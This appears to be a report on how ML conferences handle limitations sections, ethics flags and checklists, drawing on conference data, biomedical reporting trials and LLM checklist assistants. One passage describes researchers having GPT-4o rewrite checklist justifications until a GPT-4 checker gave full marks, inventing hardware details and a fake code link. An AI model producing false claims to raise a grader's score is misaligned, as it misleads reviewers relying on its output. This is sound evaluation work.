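- human rights, including surveillance.

NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper for a major concern not to lower its score before the ethics review. A flagged paper can already be rejected if the concern proves justified, so a lower score would penalise the authors before anyone had checked. Reviewers should score the paper as if the concern were unfounded and revise the score later if necessary.

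### Faulty reviews at ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has asked for three main scores since February 2025: soundness, excitement and an overall recommendation. Its approach to limitations differs from that of NeurIPS in several ways:

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ARR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check on limitations | Have the authors addressed them adequately? | Is the compulsory section missing? |
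| Rule on admitted limitations | Reward authors for them | Do not simply list them as weaknesses |
| Flagging for ethics review | Choose from eight kinds of concern | Explain the concern in writing |
| Who reports a faulty review | Area chairs and senior area chairs | Authors as well as chairs |

ARR lets reviewers argue that an admitted limitation invalidates the work, but they have to give reasons. Copying the paper's own list of limitations into the "weaknesses" box is not enough.

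Authors can report reviews that break the rules, using codes from I1 to I12. ARR prints most of the codes next to the relevant guidance for reviewers: I1 by the advice to be specific, I3 by the rule that the text must justify the soundness score, and I4 by the advice on tone. The rule on limitations is in a list of common reviewing mistakes marked I2 and I10, so authors could presumably use I2 to report a reviewer who copied their limitations section.

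ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) require the area chair to consider each complaint and record whether it was justified. This gives authors some protection against a low soundness score, but much less against a low excitement score, which ARR treats as a matter of taste that needs no explicit reasons. A reviewer put off by a frank limitations section could call the paper sound but unexciting, and nobody could tell that the limitations section was the reason.

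### A limitations comment for the X-ray paper

Suppose the X-ray team's submission says that all 400 scans came from adults at one hospital. A poor reviewer might write:

> The authors admit that they tested at only one hospital, so the results may not generalise. This is a major weakness.

The reviewer has learned this from the authors and added nothing. A better answer to the NeurIPS question would be:

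> The disclosures are mostly adequate. The authors say clearly that they tested on adults at one hospital. I have not lowered my score for this, because they claim nothing about other hospitals. But they do not report how many of the 368 accepted drafts radiologists corrected before signing. The lower acceptance rate on the older scanner (83%, against 95% on the newer one) appears only in the appendix, and hospitals with old equipment need to see it in the main text. I would also like the authors to discuss what could happen if a clinic without a radiologist sent the drafts straight to patients. None of this requires a new experiment.

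The authors can act on every sentence of this. If the number of corrected drafts could change the score, the reviewer should also ask for that number under "Questions" and say what would count as too many.

### What happens to a flagged paper

Suppose the reviewer notices that the paper doesn't say whether patients agreed to the use of their reports. The reviewer ticks "data privacy, copyright and consent", which sends the paper to ethics review.

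At NeurIPS, the main reviewers, the area chair and the authors can read the ethics reviewers' anonymous comments. The conference doesn't publicly label flagged papers, so a mistaken flag shouldn't damage the authors' reputation.

The X-ray team might reply in writing that the hospital's ethics board approved the study and waived consent because the team had removed patients' names, and could promise to add this to the final version. The main reviewers and the area chair then take the comments and the reply into account, but only the program chairs can reject the paper purely on ethical grounds.

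At ARR, the ethics committee recommends whether to accept, revise or reject a paper. Ethics review runs in parallel with the main review, so an area chair who first notices a problem while writing the meta-review is generally too late to get an ethics review in the same cycle.

### How many papers conferences flag and reject

Conferences flag a small percentage of papers and reject very few of them on ethical grounds. The table combines figures from several reports, which don't all count the same things.

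| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given ethics review | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Not given | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 of 1,797 (8%) | Not given | Not given |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 250 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | Not given | Not given |
| ACL 2023 | 218 | 69 | 1 rejected, 16 accepted on conditions |
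| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | Not given | Not given |
| ACL, 2024 report | 391 | 75 selected | 4 recommended for rejection |

The 2020 figures come from the blog Computational Complexity (2021) and the NAACL figures from NAACL (2021). NeurIPS (2023) gives preliminary counts for 2022 and 2023 but not the number of rejections. The last row is from ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). NeurIPS still describes rejections on ethical grounds as rare in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, but gives no number.

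The fall from four rejections to one at NeurIPS coincided with a change in the purpose of ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organisers wanted the reviews to educate authors, not to police them. They therefore assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, whereas in 2020 the process had depended partly on whether a paper was likely to be accepted. In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked authors to discuss possible harm more fully or to be more explicit about limitations.

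ACL 2023 had a similar outcome. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) reports that senior area chairs narrowed 218 flagged papers to 75, of which 69 went through ethics review. The ethics reviewers cleared 20, asked for changes to 43 and recommended rejecting six. Four of those six failed on technical grounds anyway, one was accepted despite the recommendation, and one was rejected because of it. Of the 43 that needed changes, 16 passed the technical review, and all 16 were revised as the ethics reviewers had asked.

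Whether a paper gets flagged is partly luck. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. A paper flagged by one committee had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Some flags were spurious, including some on papers whose results were poorly presented. Reviewers also missed papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs found these papers later by searching the submissions for the datasets' names.

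Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, in 26% of the papers read by two ethics reviewers, one saw an ethical issue and the other didn't. They also split in about 35% of cases on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. Both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that two of them had read, which supports the NeurIPS rule against lowering a score before the ethics review.

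Changes in the kinds of concern reviewers raise are hard to interpret. NeurIPS reports that discrimination, bias and fairness concerns rose from 13% of flagged main-track papers in 2022 to 33.7% in 2023, but it seems to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. Dividing by the 2023 total gives 31% (122 of 395). The form also changed in 2023 to require reviewers to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, they had named none for 80 papers and chosen "I don't know" for 38, so part of the rise may come from reviewers specifying concerns they would previously have left vague.

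### When an honest "no" becomes an ethics concern

Answering "no" on the NeurIPS checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. But a note on ethical concerns in the NeurIPS handbook gives two examples of clear concerns that need no ethics review: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method.

Suppose the X-ray team answers "no" to the question on harm to society and explains that it ran out of space. One reviewer could accept this answer, while another could report a clear ethics concern because the paper never mentions that somebody could use the model to forge medical reports. Under the handbook, the reviewer decides whether to ask for a revision or recommend rejection.

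The two rules are technically compatible, because reviewers might reject a paper for the missing discussion but not for the "no" itself. Still, authors who honestly answer "no" show the reviewer exactly what is missing, while a team that answers "yes" and points to one vague sentence might escape notice.

NeurIPS could reduce the conflict by tying the dual-use example to its direct path test, which doesn't require papers on generic methods to discuss remote misuse. It could also tell reviewers to ask for a revision unless the potential harm is serious. The outcomes from 2021 suggest that organisers already tend to do this, but authors filling in the checklist can't rely on it.

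### Does candour cost authors?

Organisers have repeatedly told reviewers not to penalise candour. Both NeurIPS and ARR currently have this rule, and *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) supports it because later researchers need to know about limitations, and because a field that rewards only good news encourages hype, which damages its credibility.

Some authors worry that reviewers will punish candour. One of the researchers interviewed by Smith and colleagues thought that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and another left out possible harm to society because other papers didn't mention it. In a survey of NeurIPS authors reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the broader impact statements. Almost 90% found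 it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements.

These are beliefs, and the best available record of authors' complaints doesn't settle whether they are right. At ACL 2023, authors reported problems with 12.9% of all reviews. The most common complaints that Rogers and colleagues list, along with the "other" category, were:

| Complaint | Share of all reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Relies on a shortcut, such as "not novel" or "too simple" | 5.4% |
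| Shows too little expertise | 4.3% |
| Scores don't match the text | 3.6% |
| Not specific enough | 2.2% |
| Rude or unprofessional | 1.7% |
| Other | 1.3% |

Neither the categories nor the conference's list of 14 reviewing shortcuts includes penalising authors for admitted limitations, so authors would have had to report it as something else. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of bad reviewing, because authors mostly complain about reviews with low scores. About 95% of the reported reviews gave the paper 3 or less out of 5 for soundness or excitement.

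ARR later added the misuse of limitations to its list of common reviewing mistakes. It says it collected these mistakes over past conferences, which suggests that organisers had seen such misuse, though not how often it happened. Objecting may not help authors either. At ACL 2023, reviewers confirmed in only 57% of review forms that they had read the authors' response, and Rogers and colleagues concede that area chairs left many complaints without a proper answer.

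Nobody seems to have tested directly whether disclosing a limitation lowers a paper's score. ACL 2023 accepted papers that disclosed limitations more often than papers that didn't, but this doesn't show how disclosure affects scores, because careful authors probably disclose more and also do better research.

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers punish candour by showing some reviewers a paper that discloses its limitations, showing others the same paper without the disclosure, and comparing the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, they would need roughly 400 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. NeurIPS would be a good place to run this experiment, since its program chairs already conduct randomised experiments on reviewing. Changing a real submission could get it rejected, so the experiment would need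 volunteers and a separate set of reviews that didn't affect the decision.

### When admitting a flaw pays

The NeurIPS warning about omitted limitations appeals to authors' self-interest. A reviewer who finds a hidden flaw may well judge the paper more harshly than if the authors had admitted it, but the reviewer may never find it.

Let *a* be the cost of admitting a limitation, *b* the cost if a reviewer discovers that the authors left it out, and *p* the chance of discovery. Staying silent then has an expected cost of *pb*, so admission pays when

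$$a < pb$$

Suppose the X-ray team is deciding whether to mention that radiologists accepted only 83% of drafts for the older scanner. It guesses that admitting this would lower the paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that being caught hiding it would lower it by 20. Admitting it gives the paper a better chance of acceptance if the risk of being caught is above 5/20, or 25%.

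The paper has three reviewers. If each has an independent chance *r* of noticing the omission, the chance that at least one does is $p = 1 - (1 - r)^3$:

| Chance that each reviewer notices | Chance that at least one notices | Expected cost of silence | Better choice for the authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | 2.9 points | Silence |
| 9% | 25% | 4.9 points | Almost equal |
| 20% | 49% | 9.8 points | Admission |
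| 40% | 78% | 15.7 points | Admission |

The team does better by being honest if reviewers are attentive. If they are overloaded and each has only a 5% chance of noticing an omission, the team ends up about two points better off by staying silent. The reviewers' chances of noticing are also unlikely to be independent, because an omission that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the others, so a third reviewer probably adds less protection than the table suggests.

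The numbers are invented, and many authors disclose limitations because they think it is right. The calculation also leaves out the losses of the hospital that buys the model without knowing about the older scanner, because those losses don't affect the authors' chance of acceptance.

Organisers could try to increase the penalty for omissions that reviewers discover, but a paper with a 25% chance of acceptance can't lose more than 25 percentage points. If admitting a limitation lowers that chance by 5 points, honesty improves the paper's chances only when the risk of discovery is above 20%, even if discovery means certain rejection. For side effects, the penalty seems to be much smaller, since ethics reviewers usually ask for a revision. An author who leaves out a possible misuse may expect, at worst, to have to add a paragraph later.

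Better reviewing would raise the chance of discovery more for some limitations than for others. Any reviewer can see that the X-ray team tested at one hospital, so the team gains nothing by hiding it. The team also checked 100 accepted drafts and found six with a missing finding. If it leaves out that check, nobody outside the team can know about it, so *p* is close to zero. The team then benefits from reporting the check only if *a* is below zero, meaning that reviewers prefer the paper that reports it. Authors therefore have a self-interested reason to disclose limitations that reviewers could have found. To disclose the rest, they need either a sense of duty or the reward that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to give.

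## Do the requirements improve what papers disclose?

Limitations sections and checklists have been compulsory for long enough that researchers can study their effects. Nearly all authors comply. It is much less clear whether readers learn more, because researchers studying machine-learning papers have mostly counted what authors write without checking whether it is true or useful. Biomedical journals have run randomised trials. In most of these, asking authors or reviewers to use a reporting guideline changed very little, although having an expert check the paper seems to have helped.

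### What happened when limitations sections became compulsory

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, collected 16,067 limitations sections from papers at the language conferences ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before the conferences required one. The share was 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first of these conferences with the requirement, 98.9% at ACL 2023 and 100% at EMNLP 2025.

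At the seven conferences that required a limitations section, only 95 of 15,944 accepted papers lacked one. Fifty of those discussed limitations elsewhere in the paper, and the researchers found no discussion of them in the other 45.

The rule almost certainly caused this jump, since nothing else is likely to have raised the share so much within a year. But the jump overstates the change in disclosure because the study counted only separate limitations sections. A 2021 paper that discussed its limitations in the conclusion was counted as not discussing them.

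Thaeprasit and colleagues had an LLM split the sections into short passages and label each passage with codes from a list, such as "scope limitation" or "data scarcity". The list began with 18 types of limitation and seven other kinds of content, such as future work. The LLM could suggest new codes, and the researchers decided which to add. The final list had 40 types of limitation and ten other codes.

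The researchers tested the LLM on sections they had coded by hand. About 83% of the codes it assigned matched theirs, and it found about 81% of the codes they had assigned. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the LLM's errors probably come from vague categories.

| Conference | Median words | Types of limitation per section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACL 2020 | 142 | 1.6 |
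| ACL 2022, the last without the rule | 172 | 2.5 |
| ACL 2023, the first with it | 138 | 2.9 |
| ACL 2025 | 139 | 2.9 |
| EMNLP 2020 | 153 | 1.9 |
| EMNLP 2021, the last without the rule | 151 | 1.7 |
| EMNLP 2022, the first with it | 138 | 2.5 |
| EMNLP 2025 | 139 | 3.0 |

The median limitations section has stayed at around 140 words since the rule took effect, although authors could write more without losing space for results. They now cover more types of limitation in that length, and the average at ACL fell from about 96 words per type in 2020 to about 60 in 2025.

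About 60 words can be enough to explain a limitation. The X-ray team used 61 to say that its confidence interval assumed independent verdicts, how that assumption could fail, what would follow if it did, and what a check had shown. But the 60-word average covers the whole section, including other material such as plans for future work.

A paper that mentions more types of limitation doesn't necessarily give readers more information, because the codes record only the topic of each passage. If the X-ray team writes "we tested at only one hospital", that counts as a scope limitation. Adding separate results for each scanner would get the same code, though those results are far more useful to another hospital.

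The share of sections mentioning a scope limitation grew the most, from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing kind concerned model size. Authors typically wrote that they had tested only certain models and that the results might not hold for larger ones. This is a real limitation, but admitting it reveals little, since reviewers can already see which models the authors tested. Sections became much less likely to mention constraints in the method itself after a peak in 2021.

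Authors also tend to soften the limitations they admit. When the passage after a limitation was not another limitation, it was about future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with the 32.8% expected if the passages within each section were in random order. Justifications were also more common there than expected (19.7% against 17.0%), as were descriptions of what the authors had done about the problem (8.2% against 6.3%). Authors were also more likely than expected to mention strong results just before a limitation (17.5% against 11.8%).

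These differences are modest and may be harmless, since it is natural to describe a limitation before a plan to address it. But it is a problem when a section gives the plan without stating the limitation. In 90 papers from 2025 (1.4%), the LLM found no limitation in the section. The researchers read these papers and found sections that proposed extending the work to other cases but never said that the current study had left those cases out.

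### Did the rule change what authors write?

Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that their study can't show that the rule caused the changes in content. One reason is that language researchers began adopting LLMs at about the time the rule took effect. For example, a laboratory that can afford to test only small models has a new limitation to report, whether or not a conference requires it to.

The authors who wrote limitations sections before the rule also differ from those who wrote them after. Subtracting the later papers from the total leaves only about 220 to 260 sections from before the rule, all written voluntarily. Their authors probably had more to say about limitations, or cared more about saying it. Median length at ACL may have fallen from 172 words to 138 simply because less willing authors began writing these sections.

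Part of the rise in the number of types may come from the method. For papers up to 2022, the LLM used a list of 18 types of limitation, but for later papers the list had at least 37. The LLM could suggest new types in both periods, but in the researchers' test it labelled only about 61% of new types as new and assigned most of the rest to existing ones. A section with two unusual limitations might therefore have been assigned one type in 2022 and two in 2023.

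A better test would compare these papers with papers from the same years at a conference without the rule. LLMs changed research at both conferences, so if the content changed only where the section was required, the rule would be the more likely cause.

The study also compared research areas. Papers on summarisation reported relying on automatic metrics about three times as often as expected, and papers on human-centred language technology mentioned social and ethical risks nearly six times as often. But only 32 of 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the average. Thaeprasit and colleagues conclude that authors across the field report limitations in much the same way. That may overstate the similarity, because testing so many combinations at once required a very strict threshold, which moderate differences would not have met.

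Papers written entirely by authors at large companies mentioned scope limitations less often than papers with no such authors (56.6% against 63.6%). The company researchers may have tested more models, or they may have been less open about what they left out. Counting reported limitations can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show which limitations the researchers should have reported.

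### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published ARR checklists of 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. Of these, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, which generally takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation.

For 53% of main-track papers, authors did not answer "yes" when asked whether they had discussed potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work, but the answers don't establish that. Authors appear to have answered "no" for only 223 papers, or 12%. For the other 41% or so, they must have chosen "not applicable", which ARR does not require them to explain.

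An honest "no" is better than a false "yes", and "not applicable" can also be right. A paper on word order in Finnish may have no risk worth discussing, whereas a paper on imitating people's writing styles surely does. Jinnath and Zhao did not read a sample of the papers, so they could not tell how many authors chose "not applicable" correctly.

Jinnath and Zhao found papers whose "yes" answer on risks referred to a limitations section that covered only technical details. The share of main-track papers that discuss harm to people could therefore be lower than 47%.

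Authors who answer "no" to a question usually have to explain why. Across the whole checklist, 44.9% of 2,074 such explanations in the main track were empty or no more than ten words long. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a crude measure. The six-word reply "Our data contains no personal information" could fully answer a question about protecting people's identities, while a much longer reply could fail to answer it.

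The more reliable finding is that 213 explanations, about 10%, were empty. Explanations were missing most often for the question on risks, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers. ARR could have desk-rejected these papers for the omissions but evidently did not.

Many checklists also contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might answer "no" when asked whether they used or created any code, data or models, then "yes" when asked whether they documented them. The abstract reports such contradictions in 6% of all checklists, but the detailed results report them in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%) and 18.1% of Findings checklists, which can't average to 6%.

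Contradictions suggest that authors filled in the checklist carelessly, but the paper itself can still be careful. The published checklist may also be older than the final text, because authors often revise a paper after submitting the checklist.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable follow-up questions when they can't apply and reject empty explanations. Both changes would be easy to make and would remove obvious errors. Their proposal for a minimum word count is less convincing, since authors could meet it by padding. They also want reviewers to look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks, which might do more good but would take more time.

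In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", compared with 55.5% in Findings. One might expect a larger gap if better papers tended to have more careful reporting, but the comparison is limited because it includes no rejected papers.

### Earlier evidence on checklists

In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) studied 10,405 submissions, including rejected papers, to four language conferences in 2020 and 2021, when authors completed an older checklist about reproducibility. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted.

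This gave authors an apparent reason to tick everything, but the 664 papers with "yes" to every question had acceptance rates between 3 and 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were just trying to get past the form. They take the result as a sign that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than the answers on the form.

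Careful authors may simply do better research, and the link between "yes" answers and acceptance didn't always hold. At NeurIPS 2019, papers with a "yes" answer had a below-average acceptance rate for all but one of the questions about experiments.

Reporting may have improved after the checklist arrived. Eight of ten items were more common afterwards than in 50 EMNLP 2018 papers that researchers had checked by hand. However, the later figures come from authors' own answers, and authors tend to answer generously. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but only 27.7% of papers passed when a reviewer checked. Answers hardly changed across the four language conferences, so any improvement seems to have stopped early.

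Reviewers did not always insist on the information either. In some papers, the authors collected new data but neither shared it nor described how they had collected it. Conferences still accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% of all papers in the study. But about 77% of reviewers called the checklist at least somewhat useful for judging a submission.

### The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020

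Two studies from 2021 examined these compulsory statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. Their median length was 138 words, nearly the same as for limitations sections at EMNLP 2025.

About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by calling the statement "not applicable". The rate was understandably higher for theory papers (25%) than for papers on the social aspects of machine learning (1%).

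Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is weak evidence, because the count misses benefits and harms described in other words, such as a warning that a system could put people out of work.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any, writing in one case that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others discussed only technical effects. Of the themes the researchers counted, efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30% of statements, while 19% discussed privacy and 6% discussed jobs.

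Other authors were much more specific. In a paper on planning the work of community health workers, one team warned that a data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation and that automation might replace the workers. A health service could act on both warnings. The statement in the paper on GPT-3, an early LLM, was 4,337 words long and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

NeurIPS required a statement, which some authors used for a serious discussion while others did the minimum. Ashurst and colleagues blame weak incentives, since the conference set no standard for the statement's quality. They also think one year was too short to judge the requirement, because authors had little official guidance and few examples to follow.

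### Randomised trials at biomedical journals

None of these studies can separate the effect of a requirement from everything else that changed. A randomised trial can, because it assigns the requirement to papers at random, so other influences, such as careful authors and new technology, should affect both groups equally.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist from ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research, at the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts from March to June 2015 into two groups and asked authors in one group to submit a completed checklist showing the page where the paper covered each item. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial.

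The researchers then assessed the 672 papers the journal accepted. Two people read each paper without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled their disagreements.

No paper in either group met all 38 items. That was a demanding target, but papers in the checklist group came only slightly closer to it. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Only the item on how the animals were kept improved significantly, from 52.1% to 74.1%.

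The checklist barely changed reporting on the two items closest to limitations and side effects. The share of papers that met the item on the study's limitations was 26.5% without the checklist and 28.3% with it (the 95% interval for the difference was about −5 to 9 points). For adverse events in the animals, the shares were 1.2% and 1.8%. The checklist also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

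Authors completed the checklist for 301 of the 332 papers in that group, so refusals don't explain the result. A likelier reason is that nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers. Hair and colleagues also cite a study of ten Nature journals, where reporting improved relative to other journals after the ten began requiring a checklist at the first revision. That study wasn't randomised, but authors may well try harder to satisfy the editor once they have reached a revision.

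Another approach is to remind reviewers what to check. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials, one on reports of medical trials at seven journals and the other on trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. Half of the manuscripts got the usual review. For the other half, reviewers also received an email listing ten important, often badly reported items, with a request to check for each one.

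In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to help authors while they were still writing. Half received a template with the guideline's items built in and links to good examples. The rest received only general advice and a recommendation to use the right guideline.

| Trial | Papers assessed | Items reported with the help | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
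| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speich and colleagues, reports | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Struthers and colleagues | 37 | 57% | 50% | 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) |

The two reminder trials are fairly strong evidence against a large effect, since gains of more than about 8 points are unlikely. The template trial is inconclusive. Struthers and colleagues wanted 206 authors but recruited 130, and only 37 sent in a finished manuscript. The trial's interval includes both a small decline and a substantial gain of 18 points.

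Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers already have too much work and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for the missing items, and the authors ignored them. Or reviewers might have missed the reminder because it came in a separate email.

### Does an expert check work better?

The most promising trials assigned the checking to an additional person. In a trial that Erik Cobo and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2011, some manuscripts received an extra review that checked for missing reporting-guideline items. *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, by the editors of *PLOS Medicine*, reports that this improved the manuscripts compared with ordinary review.

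Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a similar check at *BMJ Open*. A researcher who knew the CONSORT guideline well checked how completely each trial report covered it. Speich and colleagues describe the improvement in the two trials as strong and urge journals to hire such experts.

The trials were small, however. Blanco and colleagues had only 12 manuscripts in each group. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two trials by Cobo's team, with 152 manuscripts in total. Manuscripts whose reviewers used a checklist scored 0.19 standard deviations higher for quality, but the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the true effect could be a slight decline or a useful improvement.

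The pooled figure may understate how much a dedicated check can improve reporting. It seems to combine the 2011 trial with an older one, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007). In the older trial, the journal only suggested guidelines to its ordinary reviewers, which is closer to a reminder than to a dedicated check. The same trial also tested adding a statistical reviewer, and that did improve reporting.

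### How much applies to machine learning?

Most conference rules resemble the measures that had little effect in these trials. Conferences ask authors to complete a checklist, as *PLOS ONE* did. NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether the authors have addressed the limitations, much as the emails asked reviewers to look for missing items. At *PLOS ONE*, about nine in ten authors completed the checklist, but their papers changed little. High compliance at EMNLP is therefore poor evidence that readers learn more.

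Conferences have some stronger tools. ARR can desk-reject a paper without a limitations section, whereas *PLOS ONE* let a paper proceed even if its authors ignored the request twice. Every reader can also see a compulsory section, while a form can stay in the editorial office, though some conferences publish the completed checklist. These measures might work better than a private checklist, but none of the trials tested them.

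But limitations and side effects are harder to report than most items in a medical guideline. To report a possible harm, authors first have to think of it. They already know whether they assigned animals to groups at random, yet only 29.1% of the *PLOS ONE* papers without the checklist said whether they had, compared with 41.5% of those with it, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

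Good disclosure is also harder to measure. Assessors in the *PLOS ONE* trial nearly always agreed on whether the title named the species, but they agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for a statistical test. Reviewers would probably also struggle to agree on whether limitations are adequate, given how often ethics reviewers at NeurIPS disagreed.

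Organisers who want to enforce better disclosure could start with questions that two readers would usually answer the same way. For the X-ray paper, they could ask whether it reports separate results for each scanner, gives the number of training runs and says plainly that there was no external validation. A reviewer can answer each of these from the text in a minute or two.

An expert check would also have to happen while authors still have a reason to respond. Conferences could make acceptance conditional on the requested changes, which worked for ethics review at ACL 2023.

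Having experts check the papers would take considerable time but would not be impossible. If an expert spent half an hour on each of the 5,290 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, the work would take about 2,600 hours, or ten hours each from roughly 265 people. Checking only papers on medicine, surveillance or other sensitive uses would take far less time.

No machine-learning conference seems to have run a trial of its instructions for limitations or impact statements, but one could. ARR, for example, could show half of its authors the current instructions and ask the other half to state, for each main limitation, how it affects the results and whether they tested it. If 30% of limitations sections now state such an effect, ARR would need about 360 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. That is a small part of what it receives in one cycle. The people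 assessing the published sections should not know which instructions the authors saw.

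## Can AI systems find the limitations that authors leave out?

Expert checks seem to improve reporting at medical journals, but machine-learning conferences have far more papers than experts. Several have therefore tried LLMs. How well an LLM does depends heavily on the job:

| Job | In the X-ray paper |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a limitations statement | Does the paper discuss its limitations anywhere? |
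| Check a checklist answer | The team answered "yes" on error bars. Does the paper report any? |
| Find a serious omission | Radiologists read each draft before judging it, so they may have overlooked whatever it left out. Does the paper admit this? |

Detecting a stated limitation takes little more than a word search, and checking an answer against the paper means comparing two texts. To find an omission, a model has to know what a good study would have done and notice that this one didn't do it. Some omissions can't be detected from the paper at all. For example, if a team checked 100 accepted drafts but never mentions doing so, neither a model nor a person could learn of the check by reading the paper.

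### Detecting statements and checking answers

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers without the authors' checklists and had it answer the checklist questions. On whether a paper discusses its limitations, the model matched human annotators at least about 94% of the time. However, if nearly all the papers discuss limitations, a program that always answers "yes" would do about as well.

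The model's accuracy fell to about 65% on the question about broader impacts. It often answered "no" just because the paper had no section with that title, although the authors had discussed effects on society elsewhere, as NeurIPS allows. A desk check that relied on this model would wrongly flag papers whose authors had followed the rules. The human annotators also disagreed more on this question than on the one about limitations.

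Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, describe an earlier and larger trial. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, they offered authors a checklist assistant that ran on GPT-4. It worked like this:

1. An author uploaded a paper with its completed checklist.
2. The software converted the PDF to text, ignoring figures and external links and dropping anything after the first 15,000 words.
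3. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the question, its guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the paper.
4. GPT-4 wrote comments and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The author received a report that marked a score of 1 in green and anything lower in orange.

Reviewers never saw the reports. Some of the 539 people who registered made 234 submissions, covering 184 papers. Every submission got an orange mark on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half got at least 12 orange marks. Authors could therefore learn little from an orange mark about whether their paper had a serious problem.

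Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful, about 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to, and 70% planned to change something. In 52 comments about problems, 20 authors said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. For example, GPT-4 responded to a thought experiment with a request for details of the set-up, as if it were a real experiment. Five authors liked the advice but couldn't fit it within the page limit.

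The assistant seems to have improved checklists more than papers. Of the 35 survey responses that described a planned change, 14 mentioned fuller justifications on the checklist, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations. When authors resubmitted a paper with changed justifications, more than half of those justifications were at least twice as long as before.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds of feedback without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, including a description of hardware that the paper never mentioned and a made-up link to the code, and the assistant gave these full marks. A stronger model might notice that the hardware is missing from the paper, and one with web access could open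 the link. But authors would still have a reason to polish their justifications if the checker rewarded good ones.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and organisers now offer feedback on the whole paper. In January 2026, ICML (2026) offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool for 12 days before the conference's deadline. It gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within about half an hour, and again only the authors saw the feedback.

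### Planting flaws in papers

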